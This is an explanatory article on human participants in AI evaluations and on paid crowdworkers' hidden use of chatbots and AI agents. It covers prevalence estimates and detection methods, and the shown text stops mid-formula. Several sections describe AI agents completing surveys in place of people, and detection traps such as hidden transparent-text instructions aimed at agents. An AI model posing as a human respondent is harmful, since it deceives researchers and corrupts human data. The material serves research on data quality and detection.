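# Human participants in AI evaluation: their scarcity and their hidden use of AI

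## What AI evaluations ask of people

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Evaluators choose a set of tasks, run the system on them under fixed conditions, score the results and draw a conclusion from the scores, for example that a model can repair software or that it knows too little virology to help someone make a virus. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule that anyone can apply to new models. Most evaluations now test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

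Much of AI evaluation is automated, but it relies on people to make the scores meaningful. People write and check the questions. They also take the same tests as the models, so that a model's score of 70% can be compared with human scores. They grade answers that can't be checked against an answer key, and they serve as subjects in experiments on whether AI helps them. Two problems with relying on people are that few can do the hardest tasks and that some paid participants now have a chatbot do their work.

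For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched papers from 2018 to 2025 in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They found 2,667 separate human annotation tasks in 1,603 of the papers. Most of these tasks built datasets or rated model outputs, and comparatively few measured how well people themselves perform.

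### Four jobs

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as an AI system, under stated conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a large one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. The foundation brought 458 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid each about $130, plus $5 for every environment solved. No participant saw the same environment twice. The baseline measures typical performance in that population, here the number of actions a person needs to finish a level. Any ordinary adult qualified because the foundation wanted to know what untrained people can learn, whereas a baseline for a chemistry test would need chemists.

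Raters score or compare AI outputs. For *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese medical benchmark, a panel of 1,000 licensed medical professionals marked model answers to about a fifth of the test items on a five-point scale for correctness, professionalism, safety and fitness for clinical use. Evaluators cannot observe the quality of an answer directly, so they have several raters score each item and combine the marks into an estimate. Raters must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and credentials are imperfect evidence of that ability. For *DeepFact* (2026), researchers asked PhD-level experts to check claims in AI-written research reports, each in a field where they had published as first author. The experts were right on 60.8% of the claims whose correct verdict the researchers had already established. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so the figure would probably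 be higher for routine ones.

The third job is writing and checking questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of graduate-level questions across many fields. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected those that a model could answer. Question writers therefore have to use knowledge that lets them correctly answer questions current models cannot. Checkers estimate whether a question has one defensible answer and how hard it is for people.

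For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of tasks that people find easy, four people attempted each of 315 draft items with pen and paper, and nobody checked an item they had written or reviewed. Individual accuracy was 80.3%. The researchers then dropped every item that fewer than three of the four had solved, and accuracy on the 136 items in the final test was 90.8%. Some of that rise comes from the filter, because keeping only items that at least three of four people solved guarantees a human score of at least 75%.

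The fourth job is taking part in an uplift trial, a randomised experiment that compares people who may use AI with people who may not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use LLMs from three leading companies. The rest, the control arm, could use the internet, but LLMs were blocked on their devices and on the network. Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The LLM group's success rate was an estimated 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine completions are too few to tell a large benefit from a large hindrance.

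Participants in such a trial must lack the skill being tested. In the laboratory study, 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience, although half came from biological fields of study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used participants from fields further from biology, with degrees in English, film, communications and psychology. Members of a control arm must also avoid AI for the length of the study so that researchers can measure their unaided performance, and a survey of experience cannot establish whether they will.

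### What a human score depends on

GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, has at least three published human scores, although headlines about AI passing "human level" usually rest on a single number. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected published human scores to place people and models on one scale, lists 21.9% for people with or working towards doctorates in other fields, 69.7% for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited, and 81.2% for the specialists in the original study. A model that scores 75% is therefore above the experts OpenAI recruited but below the original specialists. The choice of questions also affects these scores, because GPQA's makers built the Diamond set from questions that specialists tended to get right and most outsiders got wrong.

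GPQA has no score for crowdworkers, who are paid per task through an online platform, but MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, does. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that crowdworkers scored 34.5% and estimates expert level at about 89.8%. No group of experts took the whole test. The researchers based the estimate on top candidates' results in real exams and made educated guesses where they had none.

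Tools can matter as much as expertise. For *FinanceMath* (2023), two non-experts and two holders of the CFA, a professional qualification in finance, answered 50 questions in three hours without books or the internet. They then used both to correct their errors.

| Benchmark | Who answered | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level people from other fields | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
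| GPQA Diamond | Specialists in the original study | 81.2% |
| MMLU | Crowdworkers | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |
| FinanceMath | Non-experts, closed book | 58% |
| FinanceMath | CFA holders, closed book | 73% |
| FinanceMath | Non-experts, open book | 84% |
| FinanceMath | CFA holders, open book | 92% |

On FinanceMath, non-experts with a textbook scored higher than experts without one. The comparison is a little unfair because the open-book round was a second attempt aimed at earlier mistakes, and each group had only two people. Still, someone could accurately quote a "human score" anywhere from 58% to 92%, depending on which group they chose and whether it had a textbook.

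A human baseline should be reported with at least four details: the population, the tools, the time and the incentive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes these in a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them. If participants make little effort, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

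Researchers disagree about which people to compare AI with, mostly because they are asking different questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. Such a sample suits a claim about general intelligence. McCaslin and colleagues think human experts are usually the most informative comparison for their tests, because expert-level performance is the threshold that worries people.

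A fifth label, easily missed, is how the evaluators combine individual results. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) traces the human scores on SuperGLUE, a once-standard language benchmark, to majority votes among annotators, often five crowdworkers. If five people each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, so the score reflects the group's accuracy rather than one person's. Real errors overlap, which makes the gain smaller. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, the baseline is the best of at least two expert attempts per task. The ARC Prize Foundation first compared AI with the second-best human player on each level and later switched to the median player. That change and another scoring change together moved results by only about half a percentage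 point.

Papers often leave out details about their annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers gave some account of recruitment for 90.4% of annotation tasks, but reported the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and made any mention of training for only 18.7%. Studies that evaluate models gave less detail than studies that build datasets.

### Where the people come from

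A study's subject pool is the people it can recruit from. The cheapest pools are open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 100 researchers had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 53% had used Prolific and 47% MTurk, and their most common purpose was evaluating model outputs.

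On MTurk, a researcher posts small tasks at a set price, workers who meet the listed requirements take them, and the researcher accepts or rejects each submission. A worker's approval rating is the share of past submissions that researchers accepted. *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014) reports that requiring at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating was already a default filter. Amazon also awards a "Masters" label to workers with a strong record. The filter and the label are both evidence that earlier customers were satisfied, but the work those customers wanted may have been very different.

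Paying people per task gives them a reason to rush, as *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) notes of MTurk. A worker paid $2 for a task earns $8 an hour by taking fifteen minutes and $24 an hour by taking five. Researchers respond by including attention checks, which are questions that anyone who is reading will get right, and discarding the work of people who fail them.

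Some evaluations recruit more selectively, from vetted panels. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) hired 424 fact-checkers from Prolific's "AI taskers", a group that Prolific has prequalified for work on AI models. It required an approval rating of at least 80% and paid £15 an hour. The instructions allowed participants to consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so the "human baseline" does not measure unaided performance.

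A panel's expertise labels can also mislead. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell singular from plural "they". Ordinary crowdworkers scored 69.0%, crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English scored 68.5%, and local students with relevant training scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that Prolific's wording didn't make clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics.

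Evaluators who need professional expertise hire contractors. For *FinQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions about company reports, two finance professionals hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork averaged 91.2%, while MTurk workers scored 50.7%. Both groups earned $2 a question, so the gap is hard to attribute to pay.

For rarer skills, evaluators turn to professional networks. *Xpertbench* (2026) recruited its experts through direct registration, peer referrals and partnerships with vendors, and required three years of practical experience. The 24 experts in *TasteVal* had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Evaluators must also match experts to questions. *SciPredict* (2026), where 74.4% of the baseline group held doctorates, assigned each scientist to tasks in their own subfield. Referrals have a drawback, since people tend to recommend colleagues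 who resemble them.

### Data quality before chatbots

Crowdsourcing began with a good reputation. Velutharambath and colleagues trace its spread in NLP to a 2008 finding that pooled labels from non-experts could match the quality of expert labels. The problems that followed are older than ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, though it is easy to blame AI for them.

In the summer of 2018, psychologists who used MTurk noticed a jump in nonsensical answers, many from repeated locations, and suspected bots, meaning simple scripts that fill in forms. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* argues against blaming bots. Justin Sulik, a psychologist in Munich, objected that Webb and Tangney had used raw data without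 basic filters, counted people who never finished, and treated a failed attention check as the mark of a bot, even though attentive people fail some too. He estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

In a series of studies between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman and colleagues investigated who was behind poor-quality survey responses. They showed problem respondents pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The same respondents guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a well-known human bias. The team interviewed suspected bots on video and found that they were people, many with poor English, who filled in surveys for the money. They also found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale.

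Litman co-founded CloudResearch, a rival platform that sells better-screened participants, so he has a stake in the answer. Video interviews also can't detect scripts, because only humans can take part in them. The picture test is stronger evidence that the participants were human, because a simple form-filling script of that period could not have named a vegetable in a photograph.

Other fields had similar trouble. *Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification* (2021) reports a two-player communication game that researchers ran first with students and then on MTurk. Accuracy was lower on MTurk, with many players at or below chance. The researchers discarded 24 pairs for low accuracy and two more for suspected cheating, in which one person may have played both sides from two accounts. Crowdworkers were already giving rushed, senseless and dishonest answers before they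 had chatbots, so such answers are weak evidence of AI use.

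## Kinds of AI use by participants

Suppose a study pays people on Prolific to write a short essay on whether money brings happiness and then rate two chatbot answers to the same question. One participant asks ChatGPT for a better word in her second paragraph. Another pastes both tasks into ChatGPT and copies back whatever it produces. A third gives the study's link to an AI agent, here a program that can operate a web browser, and leaves it to work unsupervised. A fourth account is run entirely by software, which finds studies, completes them and collects the payments. "AI in survey data" can refer to any of these. They differ in how much of a person's judgment remains in the responses and in how hard they are to carry out.

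### From one answer to a whole account

An AI-assisted response is an answer by a real person to which an AI system materially contributed. Participants often use AI for only part of a study. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT histories donated by Prolific workers with the times when those workers were doing studies. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the median time between the first and last messages was 29% of the study's duration. The histories cover only ChatGPT, so some of these workers may also have used another chatbot.

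An AI agent respondent is software that completes a whole study in place of a person, from the consent form to the last open question. A participant who has a chatbot do the whole task still opens the study, pastes in the questions and submits the answers, and so has a chance to notice an absurd answer. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) identifies this final human check as what disappears when an agent takes over.

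Staying undetected in a managed panel, a standing pool of participants run by a company, is much harder for an AI agent than completing a single survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that the agent must build a credible account history, pass identity and device checks, and avoid patterns across studies that would expose it. An agent that completes one survey from a link has done none of this. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the company benefits if people believe its checks are hard to beat. But completing one survey and staying undetected in a panel are different tasks even if the checks turn out to be weak.

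### How researchers divide the field

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM pollution" for any involvement of LLMs in online tasks meant to measure human responses, and describes three pathways. Partial mediation is selective use, such as translating the instructions, improving the wording or asking how to finish faster. Full delegation is outsourcing the entire study to an LLM tool or agent. Spillover is a change in people's behaviour caused by expecting AI or having used it elsewhere, even when no AI is used in the study. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) adopts the same three pathways.

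Rothschild and colleagues omit spillover and distinguish two kinds of delegation, one in which a person gives the agent a link and another in which the agent operates by itself within a panel. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) distinguish revision, in which an LLM polishes a person's own answer, from full generation, in which it generates a plausible answer from the question alone.

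| Behaviour | Rilla and colleagues | Rothschild and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI polishes a person's own answer | Partial mediation | LLM-assisted responding | Revision |
| AI writes an answer, a person submits it | Partial mediation | LLM-assisted responding | Full generation |
| An agent completes a survey from a link | Full delegation | Simple agentic completion | Agentic completion |
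| An agent operates inside a panel | Full delegation | Ecosystem-embedded completion | No category |
| People act differently because they expect AI | Spillover | No category | No category |

The main disagreement is over how help differs from automation. Rilla and colleagues see a continuum with no clear cutoffs, while Rothschild and colleagues call their three forms categorically distinct. The continuum better describes how much the human contributes. A worker who pastes every question into a chatbot contributes little more than one who launches an agent, and some agents hand control back to their owner when they meet a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from software). Yet the category of LLM-assisted responding groups the worker who pastes every question with someone who only wanted a synonym.

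A sharper division between people who paste in chatbot answers and agents that complete surveys themselves is more useful for choosing a defence or deciding what counts as evidence. Finding that many people paste in chatbot answers is no evidence that agents are an ongoing presence in the panel, and showing that an agent can pass one survey doesn't establish this either.

Lin also ranks research settings by risk. Text-rich tasks carry the highest risk, cognitive experiments that run in a browser are an emerging risk, and supervised or identity-checked settings are safer. By this ranking, crowdworkers who write explanations of their ratings are in the riskiest zone, and the eight-week laboratory trial of novice biologists is in the safest. The ranking combines the kind of task with the amount of supervision, so an essay written in a supervised room seems to belong in two zones. The risk also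 extends beyond text. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range. Text tasks could still have the higher rate of AI use, because this figure is a share of assisted submissions only.

### Spillover

Spillover from AI can affect data even when a person wrote every word. Rilla and colleagues describe three forms. In anticipatory spillover, for example, a player in a trust game plays differently because she suspects that her partner is a chatbot. Residual spillover is a habit carried over from earlier AI use. Rilla and colleagues cite experiments on this form, including one in which brief exposure to an LLM reduced the diversity of people's ideas and hindered their later unassisted work. Normative spillover is a change in what people find acceptable. As AI use becomes ordinary, participants feel freer to use it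 in studies too. The evidence for anticipatory and normative spillover is mainly plausible examples.

Contamination means AI-produced content in data that should record human responses. It doesn't cover spillover, because removing every AI-written answer would still leave the suspicious player's responses in the data. Designers of randomised trials use both words differently. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), both refer to AI reaching people who were supposed to work without it, and the remedies include monitoring AI use and randomising whole groups instead of individuals.

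### Carelessness, fraud and broken rules

Inattention is a separate problem from AI use, although AI can hide it. Participants who hadn't read the question used to give themselves away with senseless answers, but *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* warns that they can now produce fluent, relevant ones. A conscientious participant may also read everything closely and then ask a chatbot to check her reasoning. An attention check will correctly pass her, but it won't show whether she used a chatbot.

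Fraud, meaning lying about who is taking part, can occur without AI. A person who bought someone else's worker account may answer every question unaided. Web search can also spoil a result without a chatbot. If a participant looks up an answer in a closed-book test, the score no longer measures what they know.

Sehgal and colleagues counted AI assistance whether or not the study allowed it, and they told their classifier not to call it cheating. They separately recorded whether the messages contained a visible rule on AI. They checked by hand the 73 assisted submissions that the classifier had marked as prohibited, and confirmed a ban in 61. They didn't know the study's policy for most submissions, so the total number of assisted submissions doesn't show how many broke the rules.

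Researchers disagree about what to permit. In a survey of 155 researchers, Velutharambath and colleagues received 120 answers on when crowdworkers may acceptably use LLMs. Of these, 14 said never, 61 named situations in which some help would be fine, and 40 pointed to studies that are about AI use. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions had not forbidden.

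Participants' AI use can ruin a measurement even when the study permits it, but not every forbidden use does. If a study bans all AI and a participant asks a chatbot what "Likert scale" means before giving her honest rating, she has broken the rule, but the rating still reflects her own opinion.

### Contamination depends on what is measured

Sehgal and colleagues used an LLM classifier to sort 46,691 exchanges with ChatGPT by whether ChatGPT had contributed to the participant's response. They counted a contribution when ChatGPT supplied or materially added something that the study sought from the participant. Explaining the instructions did not count, and neither did editing or translating an answer whose substance the participant had already provided. The lead author coded 100 submissions by hand and agreed with the classifier on 88 of them. The classifier had to infer what each study was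 measuring from the study's title, its publisher and whatever the participant had typed or pasted.

Under their rule, whether AI use counts as contamination depends on what the evaluation is meant to estimate. A baseline for unaided human performance needs participants' own solutions, so a chatbot's solutions contaminate it. If a rater lets an LLM pick the score, the evaluation compares one AI with another's judgment instead of a human's. Question writers are different because the evaluation doesn't measure them. If an expert uses a chatbot to tidy the wording of an exam question, the question only needs to remain correct and hard.

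Lin similarly says researchers should specify a study's "target cognitive system", which could be a person alone or a person with the tools she normally uses. Rilla and colleagues ask when AI-assisted behaviour stops being pollution and becomes part of the baseline. No single date can apply to every evaluation, because two evaluations run in the same week can have different purposes.

### Four hard cases

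A Spanish speaker might write her opinion in Spanish and have a chatbot translate it into English. If the translation is accurate, her response still shows which of two AI answers she prefers and why, but it is useless for studying how non-native speakers write. Translating the material she has to judge is riskier than translating her reply, because she can't tell from a translation whether the original English was clumsy. Rilla and colleagues count translation as partial mediation, whereas Sehgal and colleagues exclude it when the substance is the participant's own and include it when translation is the task. Estimates of "AI use" that treat translation differently therefore measure different things.

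An AI summary at the top of search results is harder to classify, because the participant may have asked only for a web search. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) ran 24,000 queries on Google across 243 countries. In the seven countries where AI answers had already appeared in 2024, exposure to them rose by an average of 67% the following year, so an "internet only" condition changes from one year to the next.

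In an uplift trial meant to measure what AI adds, AI summaries give the control arm some of the treatment. Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries for this reason, and let the control arm read discussion forums but not post in them. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers define the control condition as 2023-level online resources. Both choices suit a comparison with a world without chatbots. If a trial is meant to measure how much a new model adds to what a novice can already find today, the control arm should have the summaries, and blocking them will probably make the new model look more helpful than it is.

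Of the 120 respondents in Velutharambath and colleagues' study, 22 named editing or polishing, such as correcting grammar, as an acceptable use of AI, more than named any other use. Wang and colleagues define revision as preserving the person's meaning, opinions and concrete details.

Real edits may not meet that definition. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021. In one condition, they asked the LLMs to correct only the grammar. They represented each text as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. The LLM versions moved further from the originals than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in a common direction. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added that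 the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

The LLMs were also given an expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about the argument, which may have led them to change more than grammar. Heavier use appears to have a larger effect. In a separate experiment, 100 people on Prolific wrote about money and happiness, and extensive LLM use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took a neutral position. The heavy users chose to rely on the LLM that much, so people with weak opinions may have delegated more to it.

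Grammar correction is harmless if participants record their views on a scale before using AI to edit their text. It is a problem when researchers infer participants' certainty or stance from the corrected text. Lin distinguishes AI use that shapes the response process from AI use that changes only the surface expression, but in studies that analyze wording, even surface changes alter the data.

In the last case, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* instructed its fact-checkers not to rely exclusively on AI. This wording is loose enough that a participant who ran one web search and then copied a chatbot's answer could reasonably think he had complied.

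The study found that participants were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of items. As an estimate for people working alone, this figure could be too high or too low, because participants who consulted a similar model would tend to repeat its mistakes, while those who consulted a stronger one would get credit for its corrections. But the same answers are a reasonable measure of what an organisation would gain by hiring such fact-checkers, with their usual tools, to work alongside GPT-5-mini, since their use of AI is part of what it would be paying for.

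## How often paid participants use AI

Published estimates of AI use by paid participants run from under 1% to over 80%. They differ mainly in what the researchers counted, which platform they used and what kind of task they set. The share of workers who have ever used a chatbot in a study can be high while the share of responses that a chatbot helped to produce is low. The share of responses, called the contamination rate, measures how much of an evaluator's dataset is affected.

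### Pasted answers

An early estimate comes from MTurk in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract of about 400 words in about 100. They chose the task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. After removing two duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

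General-purpose AI detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained a classifier specifically for this task. The human-written examples were 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study and the 16 original abstracts. The AI examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries held back from training.

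The classifier gives each text a probability of being AI-written. With a cut-off of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as AI-written, and with a cut-off of 98%, 15 did (33%). The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% reflects only the choice of cut-off. Sampling error is larger, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

The researchers checked the classifier against the task page's record of all typing and pasting. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. The other 41 summaries contained pasted text, but many workers had pasted in parts of the abstract they were supposed to summarise. The researchers therefore looked for pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract. They found 13, and the classifier had labelled ten of them as AI-written, as one would expect if the text came from a chatbot.

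Five typed summaries are too few to establish that the classifier rarely mislabels human writing as AI-generated. But the keystroke data and the classifier's results agree, which is decent evidence about that task on that platform in that month. It isn't an estimate for crowd work in general, because the researchers picked a task for which workers were likely to use AI.

Two years later, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. Everyone lived in the United States and had an approval rating above 98%. The researchers flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on MTurk.

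The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. A ten-minute version of the survey, also on Prolific, flagged one person out of 50. The gap between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be due to chance, but the MTurk figure is hard to interpret because a few people may have been running many accounts. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

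Only 67% of flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Many flagged participants probably pasted chatbot text into the open-ended boxes and clicked through the rest at random. If so, 83.7% of participants had AI help with written answers, but a much smaller share of all their answers came from AI.

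Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Their rules would miss someone who photographed the questions and retyped the answers, and would wrongly flag someone who drafted every answer in a word processor. Looser rules wrongly flag more people. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is better read as an upper limit on chatbot pasting than as an estimate of it. Where Xu and Malkin left pasting enabled, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met their full criteria.

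Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its website, but the MTurk figures still matter to anyone using human data collected there after 2022.

### Chat histories matched to submissions

Classifiers and paste logs provide only indirect evidence of AI use, from traces in a response, but Sehgal and colleagues could look at the chats themselves. They began with 767 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who used ChatGPT at least once a week and had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study. Months later they asked these workers for their Prolific records, without mentioning that they were inviting them because of the earlier donation, and 408 supplied usable records. The workers had little reason to tidy up their chats before donating them, because they had no particular reason to expect anyone to compare the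 chats with their paid work.

The records cover 712,930 submissions in more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 of these submissions (1.76%), the worker sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing the study. Many of those messages had nothing to do with the study. The researchers' LLM classifier judged that ChatGPT had contributed to the response in 7,100 submissions (1.00%, 95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). Classifier mistakes can't change this result much, because the share would be 1.76% even if every overlapping message had been AI assistance.

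Yet 68.4% of the same workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The two figures are consistent because these workers had completed an average of about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who used ChatGPT on one in every 500 submissions would have used it three or four times, and so would count among the 68.4%. Only 13.5% of workers had used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions, about 5% of the sample, made 64.1% of all assisted submissions, an average of more than 200 each. Without them, the assisted share falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. But they also submitted a lot of work overall, and the published figures imply that, as a group, they used ChatGPT on only about 5% or 6% of their own submissions.

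The 68.4% figure is less reliable than the 1.00% figure because a single wrong label can cause a worker who never used AI to be counted as one who did. If the classifier wrongly marked 5% of harmless overlaps as assistance, a worker with 20 harmless overlaps would have a 64% chance of at least one false mark. The classifier's labels differed from the lead author's hand labels on 12 of 100 submissions, so errors of this size are possible.

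A separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers gives another reason to be cautious about the worker figure. The researchers asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, a technique for asking about things people may not want to admit. Each person sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Only some lists include the sensitive statement. If adding it raises the average count from 1.20 to 1.34, about 14% of people must consider it true, but nobody can tell which ones.

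The list experiment estimated lifetime AI use at 14.2%, not clearly different from the direct answer. About 63% of surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of those had used it on a study, the survey estimate should have been at least 43%. Fear of admitting AI use is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the list format hides individual answers. Workers may have forgotten asking ChatGPT one question across hundreds of studies, or may not have thought of it as help. The donors may also have been unusually keen on ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the roughly 800 Prolific participants in an earlier survey, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, said they had never used an LLM on open-ended questions.

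AI use did not become detectably more common over the three years, even though chatbots improved a lot. Workers were more likely to use AI in longer studies and in better-paid ones, but those who completed more studies per day were no more likely to use it. About 55% of AI-assisted submissions included help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. About 52% included help with knowledge or reasoning, and some included both.

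Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of unassisted ones. Among the hand-checked cases where the study had visibly banned AI, 60 had a payment decision, and researchers approved all 60. A high approval rating is therefore almost useless for telling whether a worker uses AI.

The 1% estimate could be too high or too low. All 408 workers used ChatGPT every week, so they probably used it on studies more than other workers did. If the remaining 37% of Prolific workers never used AI and did as many studies as everyone else, the share across the platform would be closer to 0.6%. But 76.5% of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. Any chats that workers had deleted would also be missing. For the true share to reach 8%, unrecorded AI help would have to cover seven times as many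 submissions as recorded help, which is hard to believe of people chosen for their regular use of ChatGPT.

Selection is a more serious worry, because the workers who relied on chatbots most may have been least willing to share either record. Those who shared and those who declined used ChatGPT about equally often, which is reassuring, but they may not have used it equally often on paid studies. The figure also covers only one platform, which has a good reputation, and workers in three rich countries.

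### Agents across survey platforms

People who run automated accounts are unlikely to donate chat histories, so researchers need another way to count AI agent respondents. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and used an automated check of the environment in which each respondent completed the survey. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

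Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that when the team tested the check beforehand, it caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and cleared all 124 completed by people. False alarms can't be much of a problem outside MTurk, since they can't outnumber the flags. Missed agents are the bigger uncertainty, because the test used four commercial products and one agent that Prolific had built, and a fraudster's custom agent might behave differently.

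Prolific also created the check, paid for the study, and employs two of its seven authors, including Gordon. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, so its results may not hold for newer or less trusted accounts.

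The flagged MTurk responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the team gave LLM agents the same survey, they did better than people on nearly every measure, so the flagged accounts were probably scripted bots rather than LLM agents. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than any effect of agents or AI assistance.

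*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of tests. The researchers, all at universities, first gave 12 tests to a range of AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. They dropped the tests that too many people failed or that the agents passed, which left five.

The best of these looked for typing or pasting unlike a person's, such as very fast or uniform keystrokes. Another asked for knowledge or abilities that an LLM has and most people lack. Two hid instructions in transparent text that an agent reads but a person doesn't see. The last was reCAPTCHA, a Google tool that scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks. The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of the five checks as potential AI. This rule flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person and every commercial agent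 given simple instructions.

Across the seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on MTurk, which the researchers reached through the recruitment company CloudResearch. Prolific's rate was not statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% among people tested in person.

Some failures came from people rather than agents. Unlike the in-person participants, who had a research assistant present, an online participant might look up an answer or paste text from another window, and so fail a test while doing the survey herself. The tests could also miss people who use a chatbot for only some answers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

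### Correcting for detector error

A flagged share can be adjusted if the detector's error rates are known. Sensitivity is the share of contaminated responses that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of clean responses that it correctly leaves alone. If *c* is the contamination rate, the flags come from two places:

flagged share = *c* × sensitivity + (1 − *c*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *c* gives:

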